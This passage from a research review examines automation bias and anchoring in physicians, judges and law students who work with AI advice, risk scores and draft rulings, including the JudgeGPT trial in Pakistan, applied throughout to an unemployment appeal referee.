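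*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a similar trial with 72 physicians with AI training, using ChatGPT-5.1. Both groups received recommendations that contained errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9). The general warnings in the co-writing experiments had no visible effect, so the traffic lights may have caused the improvement, but the trial didn't test them separately from the benchmark information.

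### Right answers gained and lost

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, counted the answers that advice improved and those it made worse. They had 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 multiple-choice questions each, first alone and then after seeing the answer and sources from CORA, an assistant that searches medical texts and cites them. Physicians judged whether each source supported CORA's answer before giving their own final answer.

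Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, so on balance the assistant clearly helped.

By the published counts, CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so the physicians would have done better by always accepting its answer. This matches the earlier argument for deferring to a more accurate draft. Physicians working with AI often do no better than the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes randomized trials by Goh and colleagues and by Everett and colleagues in which adding a physician did not automatically improve on the model's performance.

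The counts also show that the physicians and CORA tended to make the same mistakes. Working alone, physicians were right in 73% of the decisions CORA got right, but in only 52% of those it got wrong.

When CORA was wrong and a physician had started with the right answer, she kept it in 31 of 48 decisions, or 65%. Whether she did depended heavily on how she judged the sources:

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
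|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: she switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: she kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians were good at rejecting wrong answers that seemed unsupported, but they often failed to reject those that seemed to have a source. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so physicians who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously.

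Even so, this is a serious concern for draft rulings, which usually cite exhibits and legal rules. The draft in the warehouse worker's case could cite the attendance log for its finding that he "gave no proper notice". The log is real and records the absence, but not whether he sent a message. A referee who checks only that the exhibit exists and concerns the right shift could easily accept the finding.

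### Whether experience protects against wrong suggestions

The clearest figures on how experience affects these errors come from a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious each of 50 mammograms looked, with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

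Experience reduced the loss from about 60 percentage points to about 37, which is still large. Similarly, *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* identifies young pathologists as the most vulnerable. A new referee would probably need more protection from a bad draft than a veteran, but a veteran would need some too.

Doctors also follow wrong suggestions from people. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, a post by researchers about their chest X-ray experiment, reports that physicians were susceptible to incorrect advice whether it was labeled as coming from a human or an AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second reader was more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion when it came from AI, with about twice the odds of a correct final decision. The AI also raised more false alarms, so overall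 accuracy was lower with AI (80.8% compared with 85.0%). These results suggest that an agency should not assume drafts by human clerks are a safe baseline.

### How often the drafts are wrong

Researchers usually plant many errors in these simulations. The primary care physicians received faulty AI output in four of 18 cases, and the physicians in Pakistan received it in half. If people become less careful when a tool is usually right, these experiments may overstate how often doctors catch errors in practice.

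*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), by contrast, reports a randomized crossover trial in which AI improved pathologists' accuracy. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%), and 12 readings met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. If those 12 were among the 120, about one in ten wrong predictions misled pathologists. That rate is far lower than in the mammogram experiment, even though the AI's errors were much rarer. Possible reasons are that pathologists examine the slide in any case and that some of the AI's errors may have been obvious.

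Time pressure may also matter. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, automation bias occurred in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not detectably make it more frequent, perhaps because there were too few cases, but there were signs that it made the resulting errors more severe.

A realistic error rate is hard to establish. *One note in three* (2026) audited 565 notes from three commercial AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from recorded consultations for a clinician to sign. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a verified failure, depending on the standard. Changing only the instructions to the AI reviewers moved the share of suspected errors they confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Planting an error avoids much of this difficulty because the researchers know what is wrong with the draft before anyone reads it. An agency that audited its signed rulings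 would face the same disagreement over what counts as a mistake. If it instead deliberately left the worker's text message out of a draft, it could look for that omission in every referee's ruling.

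## Experiments on judges, lawyers and civil servants

Judges have more practice than doctors at setting information aside, because the law often requires them to disregard something they have heard, such as an offer made in settlement talks. If any profession could treat a draft ruling as just another document in the file, it would probably be the judiciary. Researchers have tested judges' ability to set information aside mostly with numbers.

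### Numbers that judges should have ignored

*Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015) reviews a series of experiments on judges and adds new ones. The researchers gave judges at training conferences a short hypothetical case and asked for a decision. All the judges got the same facts, but some also got an extra number.

In an experiment the three published in 2001, federal magistrate judges set damages for a plaintiff whom the defendant's delivery truck had badly injured. The defendant admitted liability. Half of the judges first ruled on a motion to dismiss the case on the ground that it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court to hear it. The motion was frivolous, and nearly all of them denied it. This half then awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 among judges who had not seen the motion.

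Later experiments used numbers that judges are legally required to disregard. In one, the materials reminded judges that they could not use settlement talks at trial. Judges who learned that the plaintiff had been willing to settle for $175,000 awarded less than judges who saw no figure, and those who learned of a $10 million demand awarded more. In another, bankruptcy judges reset the interest rate on a trucker's loan after reading that the Supreme Court considered the original rate irrelevant. Those who saw that the original rate was 21% still chose a higher rate than those who did not.

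In this research, the officials most similar to unemployment referees are administrative law judges, who decide cases inside government agencies. They read about an administrative assistant whose supervisor had used racial epithets and fired her when she complained. She soon found another job, so she could claim only for mental anguish. She testified that she had seen a similar plaintiff win damages on a "court TV show", and half of the judges were also told the amount, $415,300. Their median award was $50,000, while the other judges' was $6,250. Asking judges to explain their awards did not weaken the effect. This is a concern for draft rulings because the duty to give written reasons is one of the main protections against careless decisions.

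One of the new experiments tested the effect of a damages cap, the most a court may award. The plaintiff was a software programmer who still had headaches and a stiff neck four years after an accident. Some of the 65 newly elected New York judges who took part read that a cap of $750,000 applied. None of them awarded more than that, so the cap did not limit anyone, but the median award was $250,000 among judges who read about the cap and $100,000 among the others. The researchers gave a similar case to 115 Canadian judges, who already knew that Canada caps such awards but probably not the exact current figure. A reminder of the figure raised their median award from $57,500 to $85,000.

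To compare these results, we can divide the change in the award by the gap between the number and the award made without it. For the magistrate judges, this is (1,249,000 − 882,000) ÷ (1,249,000 − 75,000), or 31%. The table gives average awards for the magistrates and median awards for the others.

| Judges | Number they saw | Award without it | Award with it | Share of the distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
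| Federal magistrate judges | $75,000 | $1,249,000 | $882,000 | 31% |
| New York trial judges | $750,000 | $100,000 | $250,000 | 23% |
| Canadian judges, defendant mentions the cap | $332,236 | $45,000 | $100,000 | 19% |
| Administrative law judges | $415,300 | $6,250 | $50,000 | 11% |
| Canadian judges, plaintiff mentions the cap | $342,535 | $87,500 | $97,500 | 4% |
| Canadian judges, nobody named as the source | $367,160 | $55,000 | $60,000 | 2% |

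The administrative law judges moved only 11% of the way to the television award, but this made their typical award eight times as large.

### Whether the numbers carried information

Rachlinski and colleagues acknowledge that the judges could have learned something from most of these numbers. A defendant who argues that a case is worth less than $75,000 may know of weaknesses in it, and a plaintiff who would settle for $175,000 probably doesn't expect millions. Judges who used this information may have broken a rule of evidence, but they weren't being irrational. Under the definition used here, a number's effect counts as anchoring only to the extent that it exceeds what this information justifies.

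An experiment in Germany by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) avoids this problem. Judges rolled two dice, said whether the sentence in a hypothetical criminal case should be higher or lower than the total, and then chose a sentence. The roll influenced the sentences. This is the clearest evidence that an irrelevant number can affect judges, though Rachlinski and colleagues suspect that the odd procedure may have made it hard for judges to take the study seriously.

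A more natural test, run in 2010, changed only the unit of the answer. It asked 135 judges, most of them from state courts, to sentence a man who had pleaded guilty to stabbing another customer to death in a bar. Half filled in a blank for years and half a blank for months. The average sentence was 9.7 years among judges who answered in years and 66.4 months, or 5.5 years, among those who answered in months. The gap is about 0.75 standard deviations, compared with about 0.2 for the shifts in opinion in the 2023 co-writing experiment. The judges had 13 years of experience on average, and the effect was not detectably smaller among the more experienced ones.

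One possible explanation is that some states use months for minor crimes and years for serious ones, so the unit hinted at how serious the crime was. Rachlinski and colleagues doubt this, because the whole range of sentences shifted and no experienced judge would mistake manslaughter for a minor offence. They also don't think courts that sentence in months are more lenient, since judges probably get used to their own unit.

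This result shows that a blank on a form can change a sentence by about four years. It is not anchoring in the strict sense, because the form gave the judges no number.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list anchoring among the biases that controlled experiments have found in jurors and professional judges, citing a meta-analysis by Bystranowski and colleagues (2021) and individual studies.

### Where judges resisted

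The $75,000 figure seems to have influenced only one of the magistrate judges' two decisions. Nearly all of them got the yes-or-no ruling on the motion right, and then they awarded less money. This resembles the earlier result for doctors' treatment choices, but the motion was frivolous, so the ruling is weak evidence of what happens in a close case.

The Canadian judges appear to have resisted the cap when the plaintiff mentioned it or when the materials named no source. Rachlinski and colleagues suggest that a defendant who mentions the cap seems to fear a large award, while a plaintiff who does so seems self-interested. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers tested each version in a different year, with a new comparison group of 14 to 19 judges. The comparison groups apparently all read the same text, yet their median awards were $45,000, $55,000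 and $87,500, so chance had a large effect. Judges who heard about the cap from the plaintiff awarded almost as much ($97,500) as those who heard about it from the defendant ($100,000). The main difference was that the plaintiff's version happened to have the most generous comparison group.

There is better evidence that judges are more consistent than lay people. A study of punitive damages found that juries' awards were more erratic than judges'. Experience reduces anchoring but does not eliminate it. Some anchors may also be weaker in real trials. Recordings of jury deliberations suggest that real jurors are less receptive to a plaintiff's demand than mock jurors are.

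Anchors also seem to influence judges in real cases. One study found that judges and probation officers agreed on the sentence more than 80% of the time, but this could be because both had read about the same defendant. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) found clearer evidence in Maryland courts, where officials had made mistakes on the forms used to calculate recommended sentences. The wrong recommendations influenced the sentences judges imposed. A miscalculation isn't evidence of what a defendant deserves, so the recommendation itself must have mattered.

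The Maryland judges had good reason to follow the forms, because a sentencing guideline carries legal authority and they presumably didn't know about the mistake. Their behavior is closer to overreliance than to the effect of rolling dice. A referee who signs a draft with a wrong finding is in a similar position because she has reason to trust the source and would need to repeat some of the work to notice the error.

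### Judges who receive risk scores

Many American courts also give judges a statistical forecast from a risk assessment tool, which estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime or miss a court date. One of the best-known tools, the Public Safety Assessment, calculates its score from nine factors. According to a review of six such tools that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, their accuracy ranges from 0.64 to 0.73 on a scale called the area under the curve. If one released defendant misses court and another doesn't, a tool that scores 0.70 will have rated the first as riskier 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

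Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that these tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that the evidence does not suggest that judges rely on them too much. The strongest study they describe is a randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment in 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. When judges received the tool's recommendation, they followed it 70% of the time. But their error rate, judged by whether defendants reoffended, was about the same as in cases without a recommendation, so the 70% agreement rate is weak evidence that the tool influenced them.

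The other evidence is less consistent. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) reviews several of the same studies and some that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi don't discuss. In a randomized trial of the same tool in Polk County, Iowa, judges' decisions did change, with more defendants released without having to pay and more facing high cash bonds. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out, so a study that looks only at overall rates could miss them. In Travis County, Texas, introducing risk assessments led to fewer detentions before trial and more releases without cash bail.

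A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found that the odds of incarceration were lower where courts used these tools (odds ratio 0.63). Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this a small reduction, but if 40% of defendants would otherwise go to jail, a reduction of this size would lower the share to about 30%. The risk of bias is a stronger reason to doubt the finding. It was serious in about half of the studies, and Nielsen and colleagues report that the effect was no longer statistically significant without those studies.

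Judges and other professionals do not follow risk scores automatically. One analysis estimated that about half of the practitioners who had to use such tools complied only formally, often making decisions inconsistent with the score. In a laboratory experiment, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing a machine's advice.

Overriding a score doesn't always reflect good judgment, though. Virginia introduced a score hoping to divert a quarter of nonviolent offenders from prison. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges' departures from it favoured young defendants and disadvantaged Black ones, and overall incarceration did not fall. In another study, of 62 judges, some outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. These judges were less likely to release defendants with violent charges or aggravating circumstances, while the judges who did worse were more likely to jail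 people with an out-of-state address, which is not a particularly good predictor of misconduct.

### Why a risk score might matter less than a stray number

Judges were influenced by an award on a television show but not much by a statistical forecast, perhaps because they already had another recommendation to rely on when they saw the forecast. In the anchoring experiments, judges had few figures to start from besides the extra number. At a bail hearing, the judge already has the prosecutor's recommendation, and a 1975 study found that judges relied on it almost exclusively, although they claimed to consider many factors. A second recommendation will probably change the decision less than the first did.

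This could also make a draft's influence depend on the outcome it proposes. The state agency had denied the warehouse worker's claim before his appeal, so the referee's file would contain one denial even without a draft. A draft that also denies the claim may add little, while a draft that allows it would give the referee a second starting point. This is another reason to include a no-draft group in an experiment.

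The kind of judgment may matter too. In experiments by Frederick and Mochon (2012), people gave lower estimates of a giraffe's weight if they had just estimated a raccoon's. Their estimates of its height, or of how many grand pianos would weigh the same, did not change. Estimating the raccoon's weight seems to have changed what people considered a large number of pounds, not how big they thought a giraffe was. Setting damages for pain is similar, because a judge may have a clear sense of the injury but no stable way to convert it into dollars. Setting bail may differ, because judges are often choosing between a few familiar options.

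If this is right, a proposal should have more influence when it uses the same scale as the decision. That fits the contrast between the Maryland forms, which recommended a sentence, and the null result in Wisconsin, although the Wisconsin tool also made recommendations and the two studies differ in many other ways. A scale effect would matter for the parts of a ruling that involve an amount, such as how many weeks of benefits a worker loses, but it gives no reason to expect an effect on the decision about whether his text message was proper notice.

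The anchoring experiments recorded a single award a few minutes after the judge saw the number, whereas most studies of risk scores track jail and reoffending rates over months or years. Judges can learn over such periods how much to trust a tool, and in Virginia the score's influence declined over time. A one-off experiment with draft rulings could therefore overstate the influence of drafts on a referee who has used them for a year, unless she has come to trust them more.

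Finally, judges may have had good reasons to give the scores little weight. A score estimates only the risk of misconduct and leaves out things a judge can see, such as remorse. A sentence may also depend on deterrence or on how serious the crime was. One analysis compared judges' own bail decisions with the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations and found that the tool made more errors and was unnecessarily harsh. If that is right, judges would have made worse decisions by deferring to it more.

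### Law students reading AI summaries

Nielsen and colleagues tested AI-generated legal text in an experiment with 206 students from nine American law schools. In early 2022, each student read three legal complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. One alleged race discrimination at work, one a breach of a company's operating agreement, and one unfair debt collection. The students answered factual questions about each complaint, rated how far they agreed that the plaintiff should win, and explained their rating.

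The researchers randomly assigned students to one of four groups. One group saw a one-sentence AI summary beside each complaint. Another saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the model's summary. A third saw both, and the last saw neither. Two of the four researchers worked for Thomson Reuters, which supplied the model, although the company had agreed in advance to leave the design, analysis and publication to the researchers.

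Students with highlighting alone finished in about 16 minutes on average, compared with 22 minutes for those without AI. The summaries saved no time, and students who had both were slower than those who had only highlighting, though that difference was only weakly significant (p < 0.1). All four groups answered between 85% and 88% of the factual questions correctly. Neither kind of help changed the length of students' explanations, whether students read to the end, or how they rated the plaintiff's case.

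The ratings are the result most relevant to draft rulings. There was no sign in them that relying on the summaries led students to favour the plaintiff, even though the summaries presented the plaintiff's allegations as facts. One began "Defendant discriminated against Plaintiff on the basis of his race", which is what a court would have to decide.

But the study is weak evidence that generated text doesn't influence legal judgment. A complaint gives only the plaintiff's side, so the summary repeated a slant that every student saw anyway. The researchers also chose only from the 58 complaints, out of an initial 100, whose summaries two lawyers had judged ready to publish. No summary was wrong, deliberately omitted something or proposed an outcome. And with about 50 students per group, a simple comparison of two groups has a margin of error of nearly 0.4 standard deviations, so the study could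 easily have missed a shift as large as those in the 2023 co-writing experiment.

The students also always had the full complaint on the screen and had to answer detailed questions about it, which would have made it hard to rely on the summary alone. In a related paper on the same group, the researchers found that highlighting did not change how the students divided their reading time among the parts of a complaint. This slightly eases the worry that a draft will steer a referee towards the employer's exhibits, although highlighting words is much less directive than arguing for an outcome.

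An earlier study of the same tool tested a task closer to checking a draft. Two legally trained employees reviewed AI-written summaries for accuracy and quality. They took 83 seconds per document with this highlighting and 148 without it, and said it made them trust the summaries more. The researchers did not measure whether the employees missed more errors with the highlighting, so their checking could have been worse.

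Nielsen and colleagues also describe experiments in which law students wrote with language models. In one, 59 students did four realistic drafting assignments. Using a model made them faster, sometimes much faster, but had little or no effect on the quality of their work. In another, which used law school exams, weaker students gained more from the model than stronger ones, who may have done worse with it. Neither experiment tested whether the model changed the conclusions students reached.

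### How a reasoned text differs from a number or a score

Suppose the referee finds one of three things in the warehouse worker's file: a note that the employer wants him disqualified from benefits for 26 weeks, a printout that puts the chance of misconduct at 70%, or the draft that denies his claim.

The request for 26 weeks could influence how long a disqualification she orders, even if she knows she should ignore it. The request has little bearing on whether she believes he sent the text message. The number comes with no argument for her to check or refute, which may be part of why such numbers are hard to resist.

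The 70% is relevant to the outcome, but it contains no explanation specific to this worker. She still has to write the ruling, and when she reaches the question of notice she has to deal with the message. Disagreeing with the score takes her no extra work. The judges in the Wisconsin trial were in a similar position, since the recommendations did not come with drafted decisions.

A draft ruling is a finished decision, so a judge who agrees with it only has to sign, while one who disagrees has to rewrite much of it. When a judge is given a number or a score instead, having to give reasons at least forces her to construct her own argument. A draft supplies the argument along with the conclusion, so the requirement no longer tests whether she has thought about the case.

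Officials in Catalonia, who only confirm or modify a RisCanvi rating, rarely disagree with it, while judges in Wisconsin departed from the recommendations they were given in 30% of cases. The difference in effort might help explain this, but the countries, decisions and tools also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A reasoned text also has an advantage over a number, because readers can see mistakes in its reasoning. The referee may read that the worker "gave no proper notice", remember the phone he held up at the hearing, and question the claim. A figure of 70% alone would not have reminded her of the phone. This advantage helps only if she checks the draft carefully, and it does little to help her notice what the draft omits.

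Judges worked from analysis written by others long before language models. Many American judges receive a bench memo, in which a law clerk summarizes the case and analyzes the issues. According to a first-person essay published by Thomson Reuters, the clerk frames the issues, builds the chronology and selects the legal authorities, and the judge accepts many of these choices without examining each one: "The framing, the anchoring, the assumptions, often get lost in the mix." This is one person's account, not a measurement, but it suggests that a fair comparison for an AI draft is often a clerk's memo rather than a blank page.

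### The missing experiment

A brief search found no experiment in which researchers varied the conclusion of a draft ruling and had judges, referees or lawyers revise it, though a longer search might find one. The closest studies tested access to tools and did not measure how a draft influences the person editing it. Worledge and colleagues compared law students with and without a tool for checking legal requirements, and Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly gave some of 1,559 Pakistani judges access to an AI assistant.

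Researchers could measure the effect of a draft using Rachlinski and colleagues' method, handing out a short unemployment case file at a conference with drafts that reach opposite conclusions. With 135 participants, as in the sentencing experiment, a real effect of 21 percentage points would produce a statistically significant result about seven times in ten. With 600, an effect half as large would be detected about as often.

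The researchers should first test possible cases on referees without a draft and choose one that divides them. If nearly every referee would deny the claim anyway, as nearly every magistrate denied the frivolous motion, even an influential draft could hardly change the result. The researchers would also need to decide how long to make the file. Conference participants can read a one-page file in full, which makes a draft easier to check than it would be in a real appeal with a recorded hearing and a stack of exhibits. A small effect in such a session would therefore not rule out a larger one in the referee's office.

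## Records from courts, agencies and hospitals that use drafting tools

Courts and hospitals that use language models keep records of how people use them. Unlike the experiments, these records cover real cases and months of use. But measuring a draft's effect requires knowing what the draft proposed and what the person would have concluded without it, and the records rarely include both.

### A trial with 1,559 judges in Pakistan

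The largest study comes from Pakistan's trial courts. Mehmood and colleagues worked with the country's judicial academy to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge types a question, the software searches about 128,000 court opinions and 943 statutes and passes the ten best-matching passages to the model. The answer cites these passages so that the judge can check them. JudgeGPT writes a draft only when a judge asks for one.

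The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judges, to three groups. All took one of two courses, each with six evening lectures. One course taught judges to use JudgeGPT for research, summaries and drafting, and warned them about made-up citations. The other covered technology and law in general.

| Group | Judges | Course | Extra logins per judge | Extra prompts per judge |
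|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT with targeted training | 1,197 | How to use JudgeGPT | 56 | 212 |
| JudgeGPT with generic training | 180 | Technology and law | 10 | 25 |
| No JudgeGPT | 182 | Technology and law | None | None |

The trial compares judges who used more AI with judges who used less, because many in the control group also used it. Before the trial, only about a quarter of the judges were familiar with language models. About three months after the courses, 55% of the control judges said they used GPT or a similar system in their judicial work at least once or twice a week, compared with about 68% of the judges who had JudgeGPT and targeted training.

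Use of JudgeGPT also fell. At its peak in March 2025, 692 judges and other account holders logged in at least once during the month, compared with 234 in May 2026. Some may have lost interest, and others may have moved to a different chatbot.

### What the judges asked for

Mehmood and colleagues used a language model to classify the judges' conversations with JudgeGPT. For the average judge, about 40% of conversations included general questions about the law, 17% asked for improvements to existing text, 15% asked for new text such as an order, and 8% asked how to decide a specific case. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over a family business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?"

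The classifier also sorted conversations by how much the judge left to the model. In 18% of the average judge's conversations, the judge handed over the outcome, the reasoning or the writing of the opinion with little guidance beyond the facts. In another 17%, the judge had already made the decisions and only wanted the text. If the 18% held for all 135,000 conversations up to May 2026, judges handed over such tasks in about 24,000 of them. This estimate is rough because heavy users may have behaved differently from the average judge.

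Targeted training seems to have changed these habits. Judges with targeted training asked JudgeGPT to improve or summarise text more often than judges with generic training, and asked fewer open-ended legal questions, which are especially likely to produce made-up answers. The paper's introduction says that the training moved judges towards improving and summarising text "rather than full-text generation", but its results describe a move away from open legal questions and report no fall in requests for new text. Judges with targeted training also seem to have made more requests in which they had already decided the matter. This is encouraging for agencies because it suggests that a course can affect whether people reach a conclusion before they ask for a draft.

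### More resolved cases

Pakistan publishes court statistics by district, not by judge. For each of 118 districts, Mehmood and colleagues calculated the share of judges who received JudgeGPT and targeted training in March 2024. They then tested whether the number of resolved cases rose more from earlier years to 2024 in districts where this share was larger. They estimate that a district where every judge had both would resolve 9,239 more cases a year than one where no judge did. In the median district, about 20% of judges had both, so the estimated gain is 0.2 × 9,239 = 1,848 cases, or 6.3% of the 29,200 cases that the average district resolves in a year.

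The effect is positive in every version of the analysis, but its size is hard to believe. The average district has about 20 judges, so 9,239 extra cases would be 462 for each trained judge. That is about 38 a month, or a third of the 115 cases the average judge already decides. From March to August 2024, when only the first 487 judges and a few test users had accounts, they held about 30,300 conversations with JudgeGPT, or 62 per judge. If the estimate were right, each judge would have decided about 231 extra cases in those six months. One conversation can help with several cases, but almost four extra cases per conversation seems too many, especially when so many conversations were general questions.

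One possible explanation is that the shares were not fully random. According to Mehmood and colleagues' analysis plan, 979 judges signed up in the first wave, and a lottery gave 487 of them access in March 2024 and the other 492 in September. But a district's share depended on how many of its judges had volunteered as well as on the lottery, and courts with many volunteers may have been improving for other reasons. The researchers found no detectable relation between a district's share and its characteristics before the trial, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

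The court statistics are also noisy. Pakistan's district courts resolved 1.8 million cases in 2022, 3.3 million in 2023 and 5.0 million in 2024, and 2024 is the only year of data after the trial began. A summary table also gives the share of trained judges a maximum value of 48, which is impossible for a share. This may be only a labelling mistake, and Mehmood and colleagues have so far released the study only as a working paper. JudgeGPT probably helped judges resolve more cases, but the gain per judge is likely much smaller than a third.

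If the gain were as large as estimated, judges would have spent less time on each case. They reported spending about 16 hours a week on legal research and writing, and JudgeGPT did not detectably change this. That comes to about 37 minutes per case at 115 cases a month, and about 27 minutes at 153. Judges might previously have spent those ten minutes typing, or they might have spent them checking the file.

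### Why a stable appeal rate can hide errors

Faster rulings might have been of lower quality, so the researchers also looked at appeals. They estimated about 0.17 fewer appeals per 1,000 resolved cases in the median district, compared with an average of 19.4. The decrease is only marginally significant, but there is no sign of an increase. These appeals are within the district courts, where a different judge hears them. The researchers say it may take years to learn how often higher courts reverse the rulings.

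Every contested case has a loser who might appeal. A draft that leads a judge to rule for the wrong party therefore raises the appeal rate only if people who lose wrongly appeal more often than other losers. Suppose they appeal twice as often, at 4% instead of 2%, and that JudgeGPT makes an extra 5% of its users' rulings wrong. Every 1,000 of those rulings would then include 50 more wrong ones and lead to one more appeal. Only a fifth of the judges in the median district had the tool through the first wave, so the district's rate would rise by about 0.2 appeals per 1,000 rulings. That is a relative increase of about 1%, probably too small for the study to detect reliably.

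People may also not notice the error. A worker without a lawyer may not know that a text message can count as proper notice, so he would not appeal on that ground. The appeal judge may also use JudgeGPT, and the search may return the same ten passages. If those passages omit a recent decision, both judges could apply the old rule, and the appeal would fail. Errors shared by the judge, the parties and the appeal judge would therefore hardly appear in these statistics.

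### The text of the rulings

The judges submitted about 4,000 of their own opinions as coursework, some written before they had the tool and some after. Software that detects machine-written text classified about 15% of the control group's text as AI-generated. The share was about 8.5 percentage points higher for judges who used JudgeGPT with targeted training and 28 points higher for those who used it with generic training. Judges who were not taught to use the tool carefully may therefore have copied more from it. But the 28-point estimate is very imprecise, and the two differences from the control group were not jointly statistically significant (p = 0.16).

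To measure quality, the researchers had another OpenAI model compare earlier and later opinions by the same judge. It preferred the later ones about 59% of the time for JudgeGPT users with targeted training and 42% of the time for the control group, a difference that again could be due to chance. Because a model might favour prose that a similar model helped to write, two Pakistani lawyers also rated 90 of the pairs. They agreed with the model 71% of the time and with each other 73% of the time, so the measure captures something lawyers value. But it covers qualities such as clarity, the presentation of facts and legal reasoning, and a ruling for the wrong party can score well on all of these.

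A model also scored the opinions from 0 to 3 for language biased against women and for language that favoured Islam more than the case required. Neither score changed detectably. The control group's average gender score was 0.26, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect of JudgeGPT with targeted training runs from about −0.14 to 0.16, so an increase of more than half the control group's average is still possible.

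The paper concludes that there was no evidence of increased bias in "the case outcomes or judicial language". But the researchers scored only the language, and published no table of how often each kind of party won. Judges can write politely about women and still reject their claims more often than before.

### What nobody compared

The trial did not measure how JudgeGPT's drafts influenced judges, because nobody compared what it proposed with what the judge then ruled. The model that classified the conversations was given only the judges' prompts. So when a judge asked whether to grant bail, the published data include the request but not the answer or the ruling.

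The platform stored the conversations, so researchers could probably match some of them to the rulings, but agreement between the two would not by itself show influence. Comparing outcomes between the randomly assigned groups would be better. If judges with JudgeGPT granted bail in 46% of cases and control judges in 40%, for example, access to the tool probably changed some decisions. Like the overall rates in the risk-score studies, this comparison would miss changes in opposite directions that cancel out.

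### Judges who say they decide first

American judges have also begun to use these tools. *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026) reports on a Northwestern University survey of 112 federal judges. More than 60% had used at least one popular AI tool in their judicial work, and 25 (about 22%) used AI daily or weekly. These figures cover any kind of use, so they don't show how many judges edit AI drafts.

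The judges Wu interviewed all said that they do not rely on AI to decide cases. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and a co-author of the survey, sometimes has AI draft a ruling after he has decided the case, in areas of law he knows well. Deciding first should protect his judgment, because he can compare the draft with his own conclusion. But he also uses AI before hearings to produce a timeline and sometimes to identify weaknesses in a plaintiff's argument. A judge who works this way decides before seeing a draft, but the decision may already reflect the model's choice of facts and questions.

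Christopher Patterson, chief judge of a Florida court, described how a judge can start from a draft and then "plus it up with relevant facts and additional case law". Adding what a draft leaves out is more difficult than it sounds, because editors seem to find omissions harder to correct than mistakes.

Rodriguez's practice seems to have changed quickly. In *Judging AI* (2025), he wrote that he would not currently use generative AI to draft orders he intended to file, and warned that a judge could become "anchored" to its response. He tested it on a voting-rights trial with about 80 witnesses, but only after he had published his ruling. The tool's first attempt was 12 pages long, but only two or three pages were relevant, and it discussed parties the court had already dismissed.

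The parties in that case disagreed about which legal test applied. The tool's draft used the test that Rodriguez also chose, but he suspects it did so only because the plaintiffs, who argued for that test, had filed more briefs. If he is right, the framing of a draft could depend on which side writes more. In the warehouse worker's appeal, the employer submitted a log and a written warning, while the worker mostly spoke. A drafting tool could therefore favour the employer even if nobody designed it to.

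Rodriguez also printed two summaries of how Texans vote from their cars, one by an intern and one by the tool. The intern's summary includes the fact that the process may take more than 45 minutes, which the tool's longer summary leaves out. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the intern summarised one witness and the tool searched all of them. But the waiting time is important in a case about obstacles to voting, and a judge who read only the tool's summary would have had no reason to look for it.

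Wu reports that two federal judges, in Mississippi and New Jersey, issued rulings last year that cited nonexistent cases and contained false quotes. The judges attributed the errors to a clerk and an intern using AI, and corrected them after attorneys noticed. These cases show that a judge's review can miss even errors that anyone could find by looking up the citation. Nobody knows how many other errors went unnoticed or how many rulings began as AI drafts, so we can't tell how often this happens.

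Courts are also buying tools made for judges. In March 2026, the Los Angeles County Superior Court announced a one-year pilot of a tool from the company Learned Hand, limited for now to certain civil motions. The company says trial courts in ten states and the Michigan Supreme Court use it too.

### Nevada's tool for unemployment appeals

A project in Nevada is closer to the referee's situation. According to press reports from 2024, the state's employment department hired Google to build a system that would read transcripts of unemployment appeal hearings and recommend decisions for referees to review. No published results seem to show how often referees departed from its recommendations, and it is unclear whether they use the system today.

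In the warehouse worker's case, a tool that works from transcripts would have his testimony that he texted his supervisor, but it might not have the message itself, which he showed on his phone. Unless someone read the message aloud, the draft might treat his claim as unsupported. The referee saw the phone and could correct this, but a colleague who took over the file from her could not.

An agency with such a tool could learn a lot by recording each case's recommended disposition, signed disposition, and the result of any further appeal. It could also include some AI-drafted decisions in the samples that reviewers already score under the U.S. Department of Labor's handbook. This would show which kinds of recommendation the referee rejects, but not what she would have decided without the draft.

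### Hospital logs

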